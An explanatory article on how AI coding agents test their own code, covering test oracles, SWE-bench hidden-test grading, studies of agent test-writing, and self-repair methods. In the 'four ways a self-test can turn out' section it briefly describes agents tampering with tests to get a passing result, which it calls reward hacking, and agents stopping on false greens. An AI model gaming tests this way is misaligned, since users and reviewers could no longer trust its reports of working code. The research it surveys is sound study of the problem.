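# AI coding agents that test their own code: when self-verification works and when it gives false confidence

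## What is a coding agent doing when it tests its own code?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing code and running commands until it ends the loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, carries out the commands in that text and returns the results, which the model uses to generate its next step. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms, though some companies call the scaffold a harness.

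An agent with access to a command line can test a program by running it on a chosen input and comparing the output with the expected output. Programmers usually write their tests as small programs, store them next to the code and rerun them after every change. A run that passes is called green, and one that fails is called red. Agents do the same, and they use the results to find out what still needs fixing and to decide when to stop. A self-test is any check that the agent chooses and runs on its own work, whether it wrote the test or found it in the project.

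### One bug report from start to finish

SymPy is a Python library that does algebra with symbols. Its `kernS` function converts text into an algebraic expression. A user reported that it crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, with an error for reading the variable `kern` before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints this report along with the test that SymPy's developers added when they fixed the bug. The report and test are real. The agent run that follows is invented but not unusual.

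The scaffold sends the model the bug report and a description of the tools it may use. The model replies with a request to search the repository (the project's folder of code and its history) for `kernS`, and then to open the file. It finds a path through the function that never assigns `kern`. Before changing anything, it writes a reproduction test, which should fail on the old code because of the reported bug and pass once the bug is gone.

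```python
from sympy import Symbol
from sympy.core.sympify import kernS

x = Symbol("x")
assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
```

The last line is an assertion, a statement that fails unless its condition holds. The agent runs the file and reproduces the reported crash. This failure is useful because a test that has never failed may not trigger the bug at all. The agent then edits the function so that it no longer reads `kern` on the faulty path, and runs the file again. This time the test passes. The agent also runs SymPy's existing tests for the module, which pass too. Then it tells the user that it has fixed the bug.

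That message ends the loop because it contains no request to use a tool. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the loop continues until the model sends such a reply, which counts as the final answer. In the sample session, the final answer reads "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." No step in the basic loop checks such a claim. The user can cap the number of turns or the cost, but neither cap is on by default, and a cap stops a run whether or not the work is finished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that the agent ordinarily stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and that it returns "something it believes works".

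### Running code and judging it

Suppose the agent had written a weaker test that only calls `kernS` on `(2*x)/(x-1)` and passes if no error appears. A fix that catches the error and makes the function return nothing would pass this test, even though `kernS` still could not read the expression.

Running code shows what a program does, regardless of what the model expected. To judge whether that behavior is correct, the tester also needs to know what the program should have done, and whatever determines that is the oracle. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines Oracle<sub>*R*</sub>(*t*) as the expected result of a test *t* in a version *R* of the program. The test should pass exactly when the observed result equals that value. Running the program supplies the observed result but not the expected one.

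Agents often judge their code's output informally. Chen and colleagues distinguish a test file that contains `print(result)`, which displays a value, from one that contains `assert result == expected`, which checks it. An agent that prints a value and reads it is still judging whether the value is right, but the file doesn't include the standard it applies, so nobody can rerun that judgement later or inspect it for mistakes.

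The expected value can be hard to obtain, which software testers have long called the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns false. Checking that answer requires knowing, from a source other than the function, that century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. A programmer who believed that every fourth year is a leap year would write a function that returns true for 1900 and a test that expects true, and the test would pass. An independent source for the right answer is easy to find for leap years, but for much real software nobody has worked out the answers in advance.

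Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by what one would point to if somebody challenged the verdict, and they find seven possibilities. For `kernS` they are of very unequal use:

- The crash itself. A function should not die on reasonable input, and it takes no specification to see that. This is the oracle behind the lazy test above, and it has no bearing on which value is correct.
- A written description of the intended behaviour. The bug report is one, but it only shows the crash and never states the right output.
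- A separate program that does the same job, such as another algebra system.
- An earlier release of SymPy, if the function worked there.
- A person, for instance a maintainer who answers a question.
- The model's own knowledge from training. This is the likeliest origin of the expected value in the invented agent's test.
- The present code. The agent could run its patched function and paste the output into the test as the expected value. Such a test will notice if someone changes the behaviour later, and it cannot notice a bug that is already there.

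The assertion would look the same whichever of the last five had supplied its expected value. Mughal and Bilal base their ranking of these authorities on conceptual argument, not measurement, and they grant that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-checked rival program. *Harden and Catch* calls it unreasonable to assume that a whole system has a single true oracle, since two engineers can want different things from the same function. Its practical solution is to let whoever proposes the change decide.

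### Who wrote the test

Three kinds of test matter for judging an agent's work, and they differ in who wrote them and who can see them.

The project's developers wrote the repository's existing tests. These tests are good for showing that a change hasn't broken anything the developers thought to check, but they are usually poor evidence that the reported bug is fixed. SymPy's tests did not include the input that crashed `kernS`, or the developers would have found the crash before the user did.

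Tests that the agent writes can directly target the new behaviour. If a reproduction test fails before the edit and passes after it, the edit changed the program's behaviour on that input in the direction the agent intended, but the agent may have intended the wrong thing. A model that misreads a bug report may write both a faulty fix and a test whose expected value matches it. A wrong expected value can also misdirect the repair, as Chen and colleagues point out.

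Hidden tests are tests that researchers withhold from the agent and run on its finished code. They don't depend on the agent's fix or its reading of the task, so they can reveal mistakes in either. For this reason, researchers usually use them to judge the agent's code, although hidden tests have faults of their own. The agent can't use them while it works. Outside experiments, there are generally no hidden tests, so a reviewer or, failing that, the users have to provide the independent check.

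### How hidden tests grade a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the best-known collection of tasks with hidden tests, from the public history of 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They selected pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's test files. They split each pull request into the developers' changes to the tests and their changes to everything else, which serve as the reference fix.

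The next step is to run the tests in the affected test files twice, both times with the developers' new tests in place, once without the reference fix and once with it. Comparing the two runs gives two lists. Fail-to-pass tests are red without the fix and green with it, so they stand for the behaviour that the issue asked for. Pass-to-pass tests are green both times and stand for behaviour that the change must leave alone. A task needs at least one fail-to-pass test to get into the collection. In the SymPy case that test is `test_kernS`, to which the developers added the line

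```python
assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
```

The invented agent's test happens to make the same comparison. An agent on a real task could not know this, because it receives the issue text and the pre-fix code but not the new tests.

When the agent has finished, the graders take a clean copy of the old code *C*, add the developers' tests *T*, apply the agent's patch *p* (its set of edits) and run the test files. If *F* is the set of fail-to-pass tests and *P* the set of pass-to-pass tests, then

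resolved(*p*) = 1 if every test in *F* ∪ *P* passes on *C* + *T* + *p*, and 0 otherwise.

A test that is missing from the output counts as a failure, and so does a patch that cannot be applied. Jimenez and colleagues call a patch "Breaking Resolved" if it passes all the fail-to-pass tests but breaks an old test, and "Partially Resolved" if it leaves old behaviour intact but passes only some of the fail-to-pass tests. Both score zero. The median task in the original collection has 51 pass-to-pass tests and a single fail-to-pass test, so the result for the new behaviour often depends on one test function.

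SWE-bench Verified, which many later experiments use, is a subset of 500 of these tasks. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team selected it after asking professional developers to screen tasks for vague issue descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. A solution must still pass both lists of tests.

### Four ways a self-test can turn out

A self-test that clearly passes or fails falls into one of four categories, depending on its result and whether the code passes hidden tests, which serve as a proxy for correctness.

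| | Code passes the hidden tests | Code fails the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Green self-test** | The agent stops, and it is right to stop | False green: the agent stops with the fault still in the code |
| **Red self-test** | False alarm: the agent reworks good code, or explains the failure away | Useful warning: the agent has a reason to keep working |

After a false alarm, the agent has a failure message to investigate and may discover that the test was wrong. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false green" for a self-test that passes on code that then fails its hidden tests. A false green gives the agent nothing to investigate. The agent sees the same result it would see for correct code and usually stops there, which is how false confidence arises. The lazy `kernS` test is an innocent example, but agents can also get a green by tampering with the test. Such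 tampering is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check in a way that defeats its purpose.

How strongly a green result suggests that code is right depends on both cells in the top row. Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 tasks right, and its self-tests end green on 55 of those 60 and on 30 of the 40 it got wrong. Of the 85 green runs, 30 are false greens, so a green result raises the chance that the code is right only from 60% to about 65%. If only 5 of the 40 wrong tasks ended green, 55 of the 60 green runs, or about 92%, would be right, and the self-test would be useful. A test that is nearly always green on good code can therefore still be close to useless, and looking only at the tasks the agent got right will not reveal this.

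A person who reads the code after each request can notice when tests pass on incorrect code, before other work depends on it. Such checks are becoming less frequent. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, recent versions of the tool start interactive terminal sessions in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones. The older practice was to ask the user. Because the classifier screens for danger, it can allow a harmless command that produces an incorrect program.

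Wang and colleagues describe the wider change as four levels of delegation, for work in which a feature grows through a series of requests. At the first level, the user tells the agent how to repair a failed stage. At the second, the user only points out the faulty behaviour, and at the third, the user says only whether the stage passed. At the fourth, the user sends the next request without commenting on earlier work. An agent at that level can discover a mistake from two requests ago only through its own tests, and it builds the next piece on its existing code whether or not that code works.

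## How do agents test, and do the tests they write help them finish tasks?

An agent working unsupervised depends on its own tests, so it matters how often it writes them and whether they change the result. Chen and colleagues studied both questions using 5,000 recorded runs by six language models on SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted all 500 tasks with the standard instructions. Four of the models also attempted them with instructions that encouraged or discouraged writing new test files.

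All six models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold that gives the model a command line and no special tools for testing. Its standard prompt suggests testing, but the model decides whether and when to write a test and what to put in it. The runs therefore show each model's own testing habits fairly directly.

### Test files and success rates

The researchers counted the tasks in which a model created at least one new test file. The percentages below for solved and unsolved tasks come from those counts.

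| Model | Tasks solved | Wrote a test file | On solved tasks | On unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 63.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 82.5% |

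GPT-5.2 wrote a test file in only 12 of 500 tasks, yet its success rate was less than three percentage points below that of Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote them in most tasks. The three models that solved the fewest tasks were the ones that wrote test files most often. The models differ in many other ways, and a weaker model may need tests more, so this doesn't mean that writing tests hurt their performance.

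Comparing each model's solved tasks with its own unsolved ones removes the differences between models. For five of the six models, the share of tasks with a test file differs by about six percentage points or less between the two groups. For DeepSeek, the share is ten points higher among solved tasks. Even that gap is hard to interpret, because the two groups contain different tasks and some tasks are much harder than others.

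According to the first version of the paper, the five models that wrote tests regularly created their first test file about 40% of the way through a run, on average, and their last about 80% of the way through. Gemini 3 Pro wrote its tests in a short stretch just past the middle, while MiniMax M2 started about a third of the way in and continued until near the end. In unsuccessful runs, models wrote tests over a slightly longer stretch and ran them more often. They also tended to write more test files. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote 4.1 per unsolved task and 3.3 per solved one, counting only tasks where it wrote any. Chen and colleagues suggest that harder tasks lead to more trial and error. If so, agents test more partly because a task is hard, and the number of tests alone will not show whether they helped.

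### Looking and checking

The five models' test files contain 8,796 assertions and 44,196 statements that print information from the running program, or about five prints for every assertion. Prints outnumber assertions for every model, on both solved and unsolved tasks. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 20 prints and 5 assertions. MiniMax M2 averaged 31 prints and 7 assertions on solved tasks, and 40 prints and fewer than 5 assertions on unsolved ones.

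The `kernS` example from the previous section can show both kinds of statement:

```python
result = kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")
print(result)
assert result == 2*x/(x-1)
```

A print statement doesn't need an expected value, so an agent can use one to see what a function returns or to find the step where a calculation goes wrong. The output can also reveal a problem that nobody thought to check for.

An assertion checks the code because the agent has to specify the expected result before the run. With a print statement, the agent judges the output after seeing it, so the verdict depends on how carefully the model reads the output and how strictly it judges it.

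Depending on the model, 70% to 78% of the prints show concrete values such as function results, intermediate values and object fields. Most of the others report an error or whether an operation succeeded. The researchers excluded fixed text such as `print("Expected: 3")` from these counts. A file that prints that line beside the real value records what the agent expected, but the model still has to compare the two itself.

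Depending on the model, 52% to 60% of the assertions in its files require one exact value. Another 17% to 23% check a property, such as whether a dictionary contains a certain key, and 15% to 20% check something more basic, such as whether a result exists. The remaining 4% to 9% accept a range or an approximate value, or expect a particular error.

An exact assertion catches any deviation from the expected value, but it is only as reliable as that value. A looser assertion can be safer when the agent is unsure of the answer. For example, an agent can know that a probability must lie between 0 and 1 without knowing what the probability is. The study classifies assertions by their form, so an exact check with a wrong expected value counts the same as one with the right value.

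### Telling agents to write tests, or not to

To see whether writing tests affects results, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had written the fewest test files, to write at least one runnable test file per task. For Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, which had written many, they removed the standard suggestion to test and added an instruction not to write new test files or scripts.

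The table compares each model with its own earlier runs on the same 500 tasks. The third column gives the share of tasks in which the model switched as intended, either from writing no test files to writing at least one or the reverse. The confidence interval is the range of changes in the success rate, in percentage points, that fits the data reasonably well. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads (input) and writes (output), and their number largely determines what a run costs.

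| Model | Instruction | Switched | Tasks solved | 95% confidence interval | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No new tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | No new tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

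None of the changes in success is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 wrote test files in 466 tasks where it had written none before, and it solved exactly as many tasks as before. Token use changed much more. Kimi K2 Thinking's input fell from about 668,000 tokens per task to 341,000, partly because the agent made 35% fewer calls to the model. Only Gemini 3 Pro's token use did not change significantly. It had already written test files in 310 tasks with the original prompt, so at most 190 tasks could switch, and 184 did.

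GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks with the new prompt, although it solved 27 that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Kimi K2 Thinking gained 43 tasks and lost 56. Across all four models, the outcome stayed the same on 84% of the tasks where the prompt succeeded in changing whether the model wrote tests.

The first version of the paper presented this experiment as causal evidence and concluded that current test-writing practices "may provide marginal utility". The current version describes only observed differences between the two sets of runs. That caution is warranted because the intervals are wide. Kimi K2 Thinking's interval runs from 32 fewer solved tasks to 6 more, and a loss of 32 would be a tenth of the tasks it solved with the original prompt. DeepSeek's interval includes a loss of 29. These results are equally consistent with tests having no effect and with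 tests mattering in a sizeable minority of tasks. Chen and colleagues also say that the comparisons do not establish equal effectiveness.

DeepSeek's small overall loss also includes a larger loss on tasks where it stopped writing tests. On the 373 tasks where it had written a test file before but now wrote none, it failed 49 it had previously solved and solved 28 it had previously failed, a net loss of 21. Its total fell by only 9 because it did better on other tasks, mostly ones where it wrote no test file either time. This is weak evidence that the tests helped, since the agent's behaviour during the runs determined which group a task fell into. But it is a reason not to treat the small totals as proof of no effect.

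The prompt affected whether agents wrote new test files, but an agent without one could still run the project's existing tests or type a short check into the command line. The researchers counted neither as test writing, so GPT-5.2 may have checked its work thoroughly in the 488 baseline tasks where it created no test file. The experiment compares writing new test files with whatever checking the agents did otherwise, and it has no condition in which agents were unable to test.

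Each model also attempted each task only once per prompt. Language models often get different results when they repeat a task, so some of GPT-5.2's 54 changed outcomes would probably have occurred with the same prompt, but it's impossible to tell how many without repeated runs. In some comparisons, the two sets of runs used different releases of the scaffold or accessed the model through different services, which could have affected the results.

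There is better evidence on whether simply asking an agent to write tests helps. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, asking for a test file is unlikely to have raised the success rate by more than about three percentage points, and it made GPT-5.2 more expensive to run. The prompts did not ask for good tests or name particular testing techniques, so these results don't cover prompts that do.

### Whether the agent runs its program at all

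If an agent can test its code without writing test files, those files are a poor measure of how much it checks, so it is useful to look at what it executes. Canedo (2026) recorded what agents executed in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, a study of how a specification's format affects an agent's code. Six models each built the same task-management program from scratch 15 times, three times from each of five versions of the specification. They could run commands and had up to 50 turns.

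Canedo logged how often each agent used the TypeScript compiler, which finds certain errors without running the program. He also logged whether the agent ran the demo script, which tests the program from end to end. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the code from 1 to 10 on its structure, completeness, quality and compliance with the stated rules.

| Model | Trials in which it ran the demo | Compiler checks per trial | Average grade |
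|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 5.1 | 8.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 8.6 | 6.55 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 4.1 | 7.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 4.7 | 6.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 3.7 | 6.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 2.1 | 6.35 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran its program. It stopped after 12.5 turns on average, well short of the limit, and only a tenth of its compiler checks passed, so it must often have handed over code that still had compiler errors. GPT-5 ran a demo in only about half of its trials, yet its demos failed 0.7 times per trial on average. Running the program evidently exposed faults that an agent would miss if it skipped this step.

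Canedo also proposes the demo rate as an objective indicator of a model's capability. The table only partly supports this. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran its demo more often than GPT-5 but received a lower grade, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran one and received a higher grade than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The grader was also one of the competing models, and when GPT-5 regraded 30 of the programs, the two sets of overall grades agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.47). Fifteen trials on a single program are few, and most of these models are now old. The experiment does show that an agent able to run its program may finish without running it. Canedo therefore advises that if an agent has not run its own tests, somebody else should check the code before relying on it.

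Newer models also differ in how much they check before stopping. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compares Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on one task from an astronomy project, with five runs each. Claude Opus 5 averaged 69.8 actions, of which 9.2 ran tests, and took 8.8 actions after its last code edit. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 20.2 actions, with 3.6 test runs and 4.4 actions after the last edit. In the sample runs, Claude Opus 5 finished editing, ran the test for the affected part, ran the project's full test suite, and checked which files had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol ran one targeted test and stopped when it passed. The two models had equal success rates, so the extra checks made no visible difference to the outcome on this task. We can't tell from a single task how often they would catch a regression elsewhere in the project.

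### The tests agents leave in public projects

In Chen and colleagues' study, agents wrote many of the test files only for use during a single repair. Agents also submit tests with their changes to real projects, and developers then keep and run those tests for years. Public pull requests show what these tests contain, but not what the agent ran before submitting them.

In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests made by five coding agents in 2,807 projects between December 2024 and July 2025. They collected the lines that the agent added to each test file in a pull request, which gave 86,156 patches. A program then searched each patch for familiar forms of assertion. It classed a patch as strong if it compared a result with a value, checked for an error, checked a type or looked for one item inside another. It classed a patch as weak if it had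 no recognisable assertion, or if its only assertions checked that something existed, that a condition was true, that the code had made a certain call or that output matched a snapshot saved earlier.

By this standard, 80.2% of the patches were weak. The weak group includes tests with real, if undemanding, assertions, so the figure does not mean that four in five agent-written tests check nothing. A patch also shows only what changed, so if an agent edits the setup of an existing test and leaves its assertions alone, the added lines contain no assertion even though the test still checks what it did before.

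New files avoid that second problem because the patch contains the whole file. Among new files, the share that was strong ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex supplied 65% of the pull requests in the collection, so its results heavily influence the overall figure. The kind of task made a smaller difference, with 18.2% of patches strong for new features and 25.6% for bug fixes.

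Banik and colleagues checked the classifier against 384 patches that two of them had labelled by hand, and it chose the same category for 86.7% of the patches. It classifies checks by their form, so an equality test with the wrong expected value still counts as strong. Pull requests with several kinds of strong check had 1.28 times the odds of acceptance, after adjustment for the agent, the size of the change, the project's popularity, the type of task and the language. Reviewers therefore seemed to value stronger tests, or something associated with them.

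The study doesn't compare agents with human developers, who also write weak tests. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) attempted such a comparison in *Beyond Test Presence*, using about 180,000 files from agents' pull requests and 25,000 from people's. They found similar shares of strong assertions in the Python tests, 85% for agents and 88% for humans. But their program could not read the plain `assert` statements that many Python tests use, and they concede that this invalidates a direct comparison of assertion strength.

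Agents did appear to try more boundary cases. Of their files, 28% tested an input of zero, compared with 11% of the human files, and 15% tested an empty list or dictionary, compared with 8%. This measurement also favours one style of test, because the analysis program detected only values written directly into a function call and missed, for example, an empty list first stored in a variable. Agents' tests also contained more code that can make a test flaky, meaning it passes on one run and fails on the next with no change to the code being tested. Jhanglani and colleagues report these warning signs from reading the code and did not run the tests to confirm how often they were flaky.

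*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful comparison, using 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects accepted between January 2025 and April 2026. Agents had left traces in 18,375 of them. Across all projects, 60.1% of agent-supported pull requests change test code, compared with 59.4% of human ones. But agents do more of their work in projects that test less. Within a typical project, for changes of the same size, 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests change test code, compared with 45.8% of human ones.

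Agents also add tests more often than humans do, and modify or delete existing ones less often. The tests they add are more likely than human tests to contain an explicit check, with odds 1.71 times as high. In the 95 projects that Milanese and colleagues could build and run, the tests executed about the same share of the changed lines for agents and humans. This measure, called coverage, does not depend on whether the tests check the result.

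These results are much better than the 80% figure suggests, at least for Java projects and more recent agents. But the sample is favourable because the study includes only accepted changes, and developers may have improved the tests or rejected the worst ones. Review may often have been light, though. Half of the agent-supported pull requests were merged within 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for the human ones, and the typical project had only three contributors.

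An added test may also run only code that the project's existing tests already run. Milanese and colleagues cite a study by Dipongkor and colleagues of 4,882 agent pull requests in Java and Python. Where an agent had changed both code and tests, its tests increased the share of new lines covered in only 36% of the Java cases and 23% of the Python ones. A test that doesn't increase coverage can still be useful if it checks already covered lines more strictly, but it can't reveal a crash in a line that no test executes.

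The agents' preference for adding tests over revising them causes another problem, because an old test can become obsolete without failing. Milanese and colleagues describe a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode had to update tests after a change to the program. The agents could repair failing tests. They did worst on tests that still passed but didn't check the new behaviour, because an agent that relies on failures to guide its work gets no signal to look at a passing test.

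## When does running code help an agent correct itself?

Running code is most useful to an agent when it reveals a mistake regardless of what the agent believed about the task. If a Python program imports a module that doesn't exist, it stops with an error that names the module, which can't be what the user wanted under any reading of the request. Similarly, a compiler checks code against the rules of the language, so a model that has misunderstood the whole task still gets a correct error report when it passes three arguments to a function that takes two. A crash on ordinary input, like the one in `kernS`, also reveals a mistake even if the agent doesn't know what the correct output should be.

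In a regression, an old test passes before an edit and fails after it. The test reflects the developers' view of what the program should do. They formed that view before the agent started, so any misreading of the new task by the agent can't have affected it.

These signals can still mislead. Some programs should stop with an error on bad input, and an old test may fail because the user asked to change the behaviour it checks. The signals also miss programs that run without error but do the wrong thing. To catch these mistakes, the agent needs an expected result to compare with the actual one, and methods that use execution differ mainly in where they get that expected result.

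### Choosing among finished programs

One early method used execution to choose among programs without revising any of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had a language model write many solutions to a problem, usually 100, and then had the same model write tests for it. CodeT runs every solution on every test and puts solutions that pass exactly the same tests into one group. If a group contains |*S<sub>x</sub>*| solutions and they pass |*S<sub>y</sub>*| tests, its score is

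*f*(*S*) = |*S<sub>x</sub>*| × |*S<sub>y</sub>*|

and CodeT returns any solution from the group with the highest score.

The paper illustrates the rule with a function that should return the square of a number. The programs and tests below are invented, but they follow the paper's pattern of which programs pass which tests.

| Program | `f(3) == 9` | `f(0) == 0` | `f(2) == 4` | `f(3) == 6` | `f(5) == 10` |
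|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x * x` | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| `x ** 2` | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| `2 * x` | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The last two of the five tests are wrong, and the doubling program passes both. Counting passed tests would select that program, because it passes four while the squaring programs pass three. CodeT gives the two squaring programs a score of 2 × 3 = 6 and the doubling program 1 × 4 = 4, so it returns a correct program. If the model had written one more doubling program, that group would have scored 2 × 4 = 8, and CodeT would have returned an incorrect program.

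The rule therefore works only if wrong programs are wrong in different ways. Chen, Zhang and colleagues state this assumption and also assume that the model produces its programs and tests independently. A model that misreads the problem can violate both assumptions at once. *BACE* (2026), a later method that revises programs and tests together, guards against such "spurious agreement" with a few examples known to be right. If a group of programs fails these examples, the method lowers its confidence in those programs and in the tests they pass.

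On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, a randomly chosen solution from OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model was right 47.0% of the time, and CodeT's choice was right 65.8% of the time. Picking from the largest group of solutions with matching outputs was right 55.1% of the time, so the model's own expected values seem to have added something beyond agreement among the programs. At least one of the 100 solutions was correct for 92.1% of the problems, so CodeT still often failed to pick a correct one. On much harder contest problems, CodeT raised the success rate only from 0.7% to 2.1%. Even 1,000 attempts produced a correct program for just 13.9% of those problems, which is the most that any selection rule could have solved from those attempts.

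### Revising after a failure

Two methods from 2023, both similar to what coding agents do now, revised a program using the results of running it. In Self-Debugging, the model sees the result of running its program, explains the code to itself and edits it. In Reflexion, the model writes a short note about what went wrong and reads it before its next attempt.

Revision uses extra model calls that could go towards fresh attempts. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared these two uses of the same budget. The model wrote one or more programs, and the researchers ran them on the problem's tests. If none passed, the model received the error message, or an input on which the output was wrong, then explained the fault and wrote a repaired version. For the comparison group, the researchers drew more programs from the model and ran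 them on the same tests. Because both groups benefited from execution, the experiment isolates the value of using a failure to guide the next attempt.

A little algebra shows why repair can lose. Suppose a fresh program solves a certain task with probability *p*, and a repair of a failed program works with probability *r*. With a budget of two programs, the chances of success are

one attempt and one repair: *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

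two fresh attempts: *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*

Repairing a failed program is better than starting again only if *r*, the chance that a repair works, is greater than *p*, the chance that a fresh attempt works. If *p* is 30% and *r* is 25%, an agent that makes one attempt and repairs it if it fails succeeds 47.5% of the time, while an agent that starts again instead succeeds 51% of the time. Olausson and colleagues found that *p* and *r* tend to rise together, because an easy task is easier both to repair and to solve from scratch. They could not reliably predict which would be larger.

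"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, a harder collection. On APPS, GPT-4 did best with many initial programs and few repairs. Ten initial programs with one repair each had a success rate 1.05 times that of 20 programs generated independently without repair. Two initial programs with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the success rate of 22 independent programs. GPT-4's best setting beat independent sampling by about 8%, while GPT-3.5 gained only slightly. Generating more initial programs raises the chance that one is nearly right and therefore easier to repair.

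Better explanations of the fault made a larger difference. When GPT-4 supplied the explanations and GPT-3.5 wrote the repairs, the combination beat both GPT-3.5's self-repair and generating new programs from scratch at every sampling budget. In a small study with human programmers, GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with a person's.

These models had better information than most agents get, because they were given the same tests that defined success. A failure therefore always meant that the program was wrong by the researchers' standard. Even so, GPT-4 working alone failed to fix two in three programs. Running the tests reliably revealed that there was a fault, but the model still had to find the cause. The gains were measured with 2023 models on short puzzles, so their sizes may not hold for other models or tasks. An agent that has spent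 an hour learning a large project would also lose more work by starting again, which favours repair.

### Tests that reproduce a bug

An agent repairing real software usually has a bug report but no failing test, so it has to write the test itself. The SWT-Bench benchmark measures this skill separately by asking for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix. The task is hard. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) cites a system named Otter that succeeded on 29% of the tasks in the benchmark's smaller version.

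Ceka and colleagues traced five repair agents through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using runs with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three of the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps that includes writing a reproduction test, and they wrote one for every task. The other two let the model choose its steps, and they mostly wrote one for fewer than 80% of tasks.

Ceka and colleagues measured how often the tests triggered the bug for only two of the agents, Agentless, which follows fixed steps, and SWE-agent, which doesn't. The rates ranged from 41% to 57%, depending on the agent and model. The figures come from log messages such as "Issue reproduced", which a test prints when it detects the faulty behaviour. A test that prints the message for the wrong reason counts as a success, so the true rate could be lower. The count also lowers SWE-agent's measured rate by treating every new Python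 file the agent ran as an attempted reproduction.

Ceka and colleagues found that in 4% to 5% of the tasks Agentless patched, the patch passed the agent's own test but failed the hidden tests. For SWE-agent, their paper gives this rate as 17% to 26% in one place and 18% to 30% in another. They attribute Agentless's lower rate to its fixed steps, but its patches also passed its own tests less often, which left fewer chances for a misleading pass. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that a pass from Agentless was more trustworthy.

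Better information helped more than extra attempts. In a further experiment on 50 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 30 tests for each bug from the report alone and another 30 with the names of the relevant files and functions added. The added names raised the number of tests that reproduced the bug from 614 to 697 out of 1,500. For one SymPy task the number rose from 1 to 30 out of 30, although for one task in the web framework Django it fell from 17 to 9. In a separate trial with up to 40 tests per task, no test reproduced 11 of the 50 bugs, which the researchers attribute to vague reports.

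Even an existing test suite helps only if the agent runs the relevant tests. AutoCodeRover, another fixed-step agent, runs all the tests by default, so it always ran the relevant ones. Agentless ran the relevant tests in 45% of cases, and an agent named MASAI in 4%. Agents solved more tasks when they ran relevant tests, but that could be partly because those tasks were easier.

### When a test misses the bug

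A reproduction test that never triggers the bug could be worse than no test, because it points the agent towards code that already works. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 173 faulty programs written by language models for 76 programming-contest problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests and gave wrong answers on the rest, with no crashes to reveal the fault.

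Twelve models were told that a program was faulty and had to write a test that would expose the fault. On average, 86.4% of their tests used an allowed input, but only 63.8% used one on which the faulty program and a correct one gave different answers, and 61.3% also had the right expected output. The models mainly struggled to find an input that revealed the fault. Once they had one, they nearly always worked out the right answer for it. When they first had to decide whether the program was faulty, the share of cases with a correct verdict and a working test fell to 49.9%.

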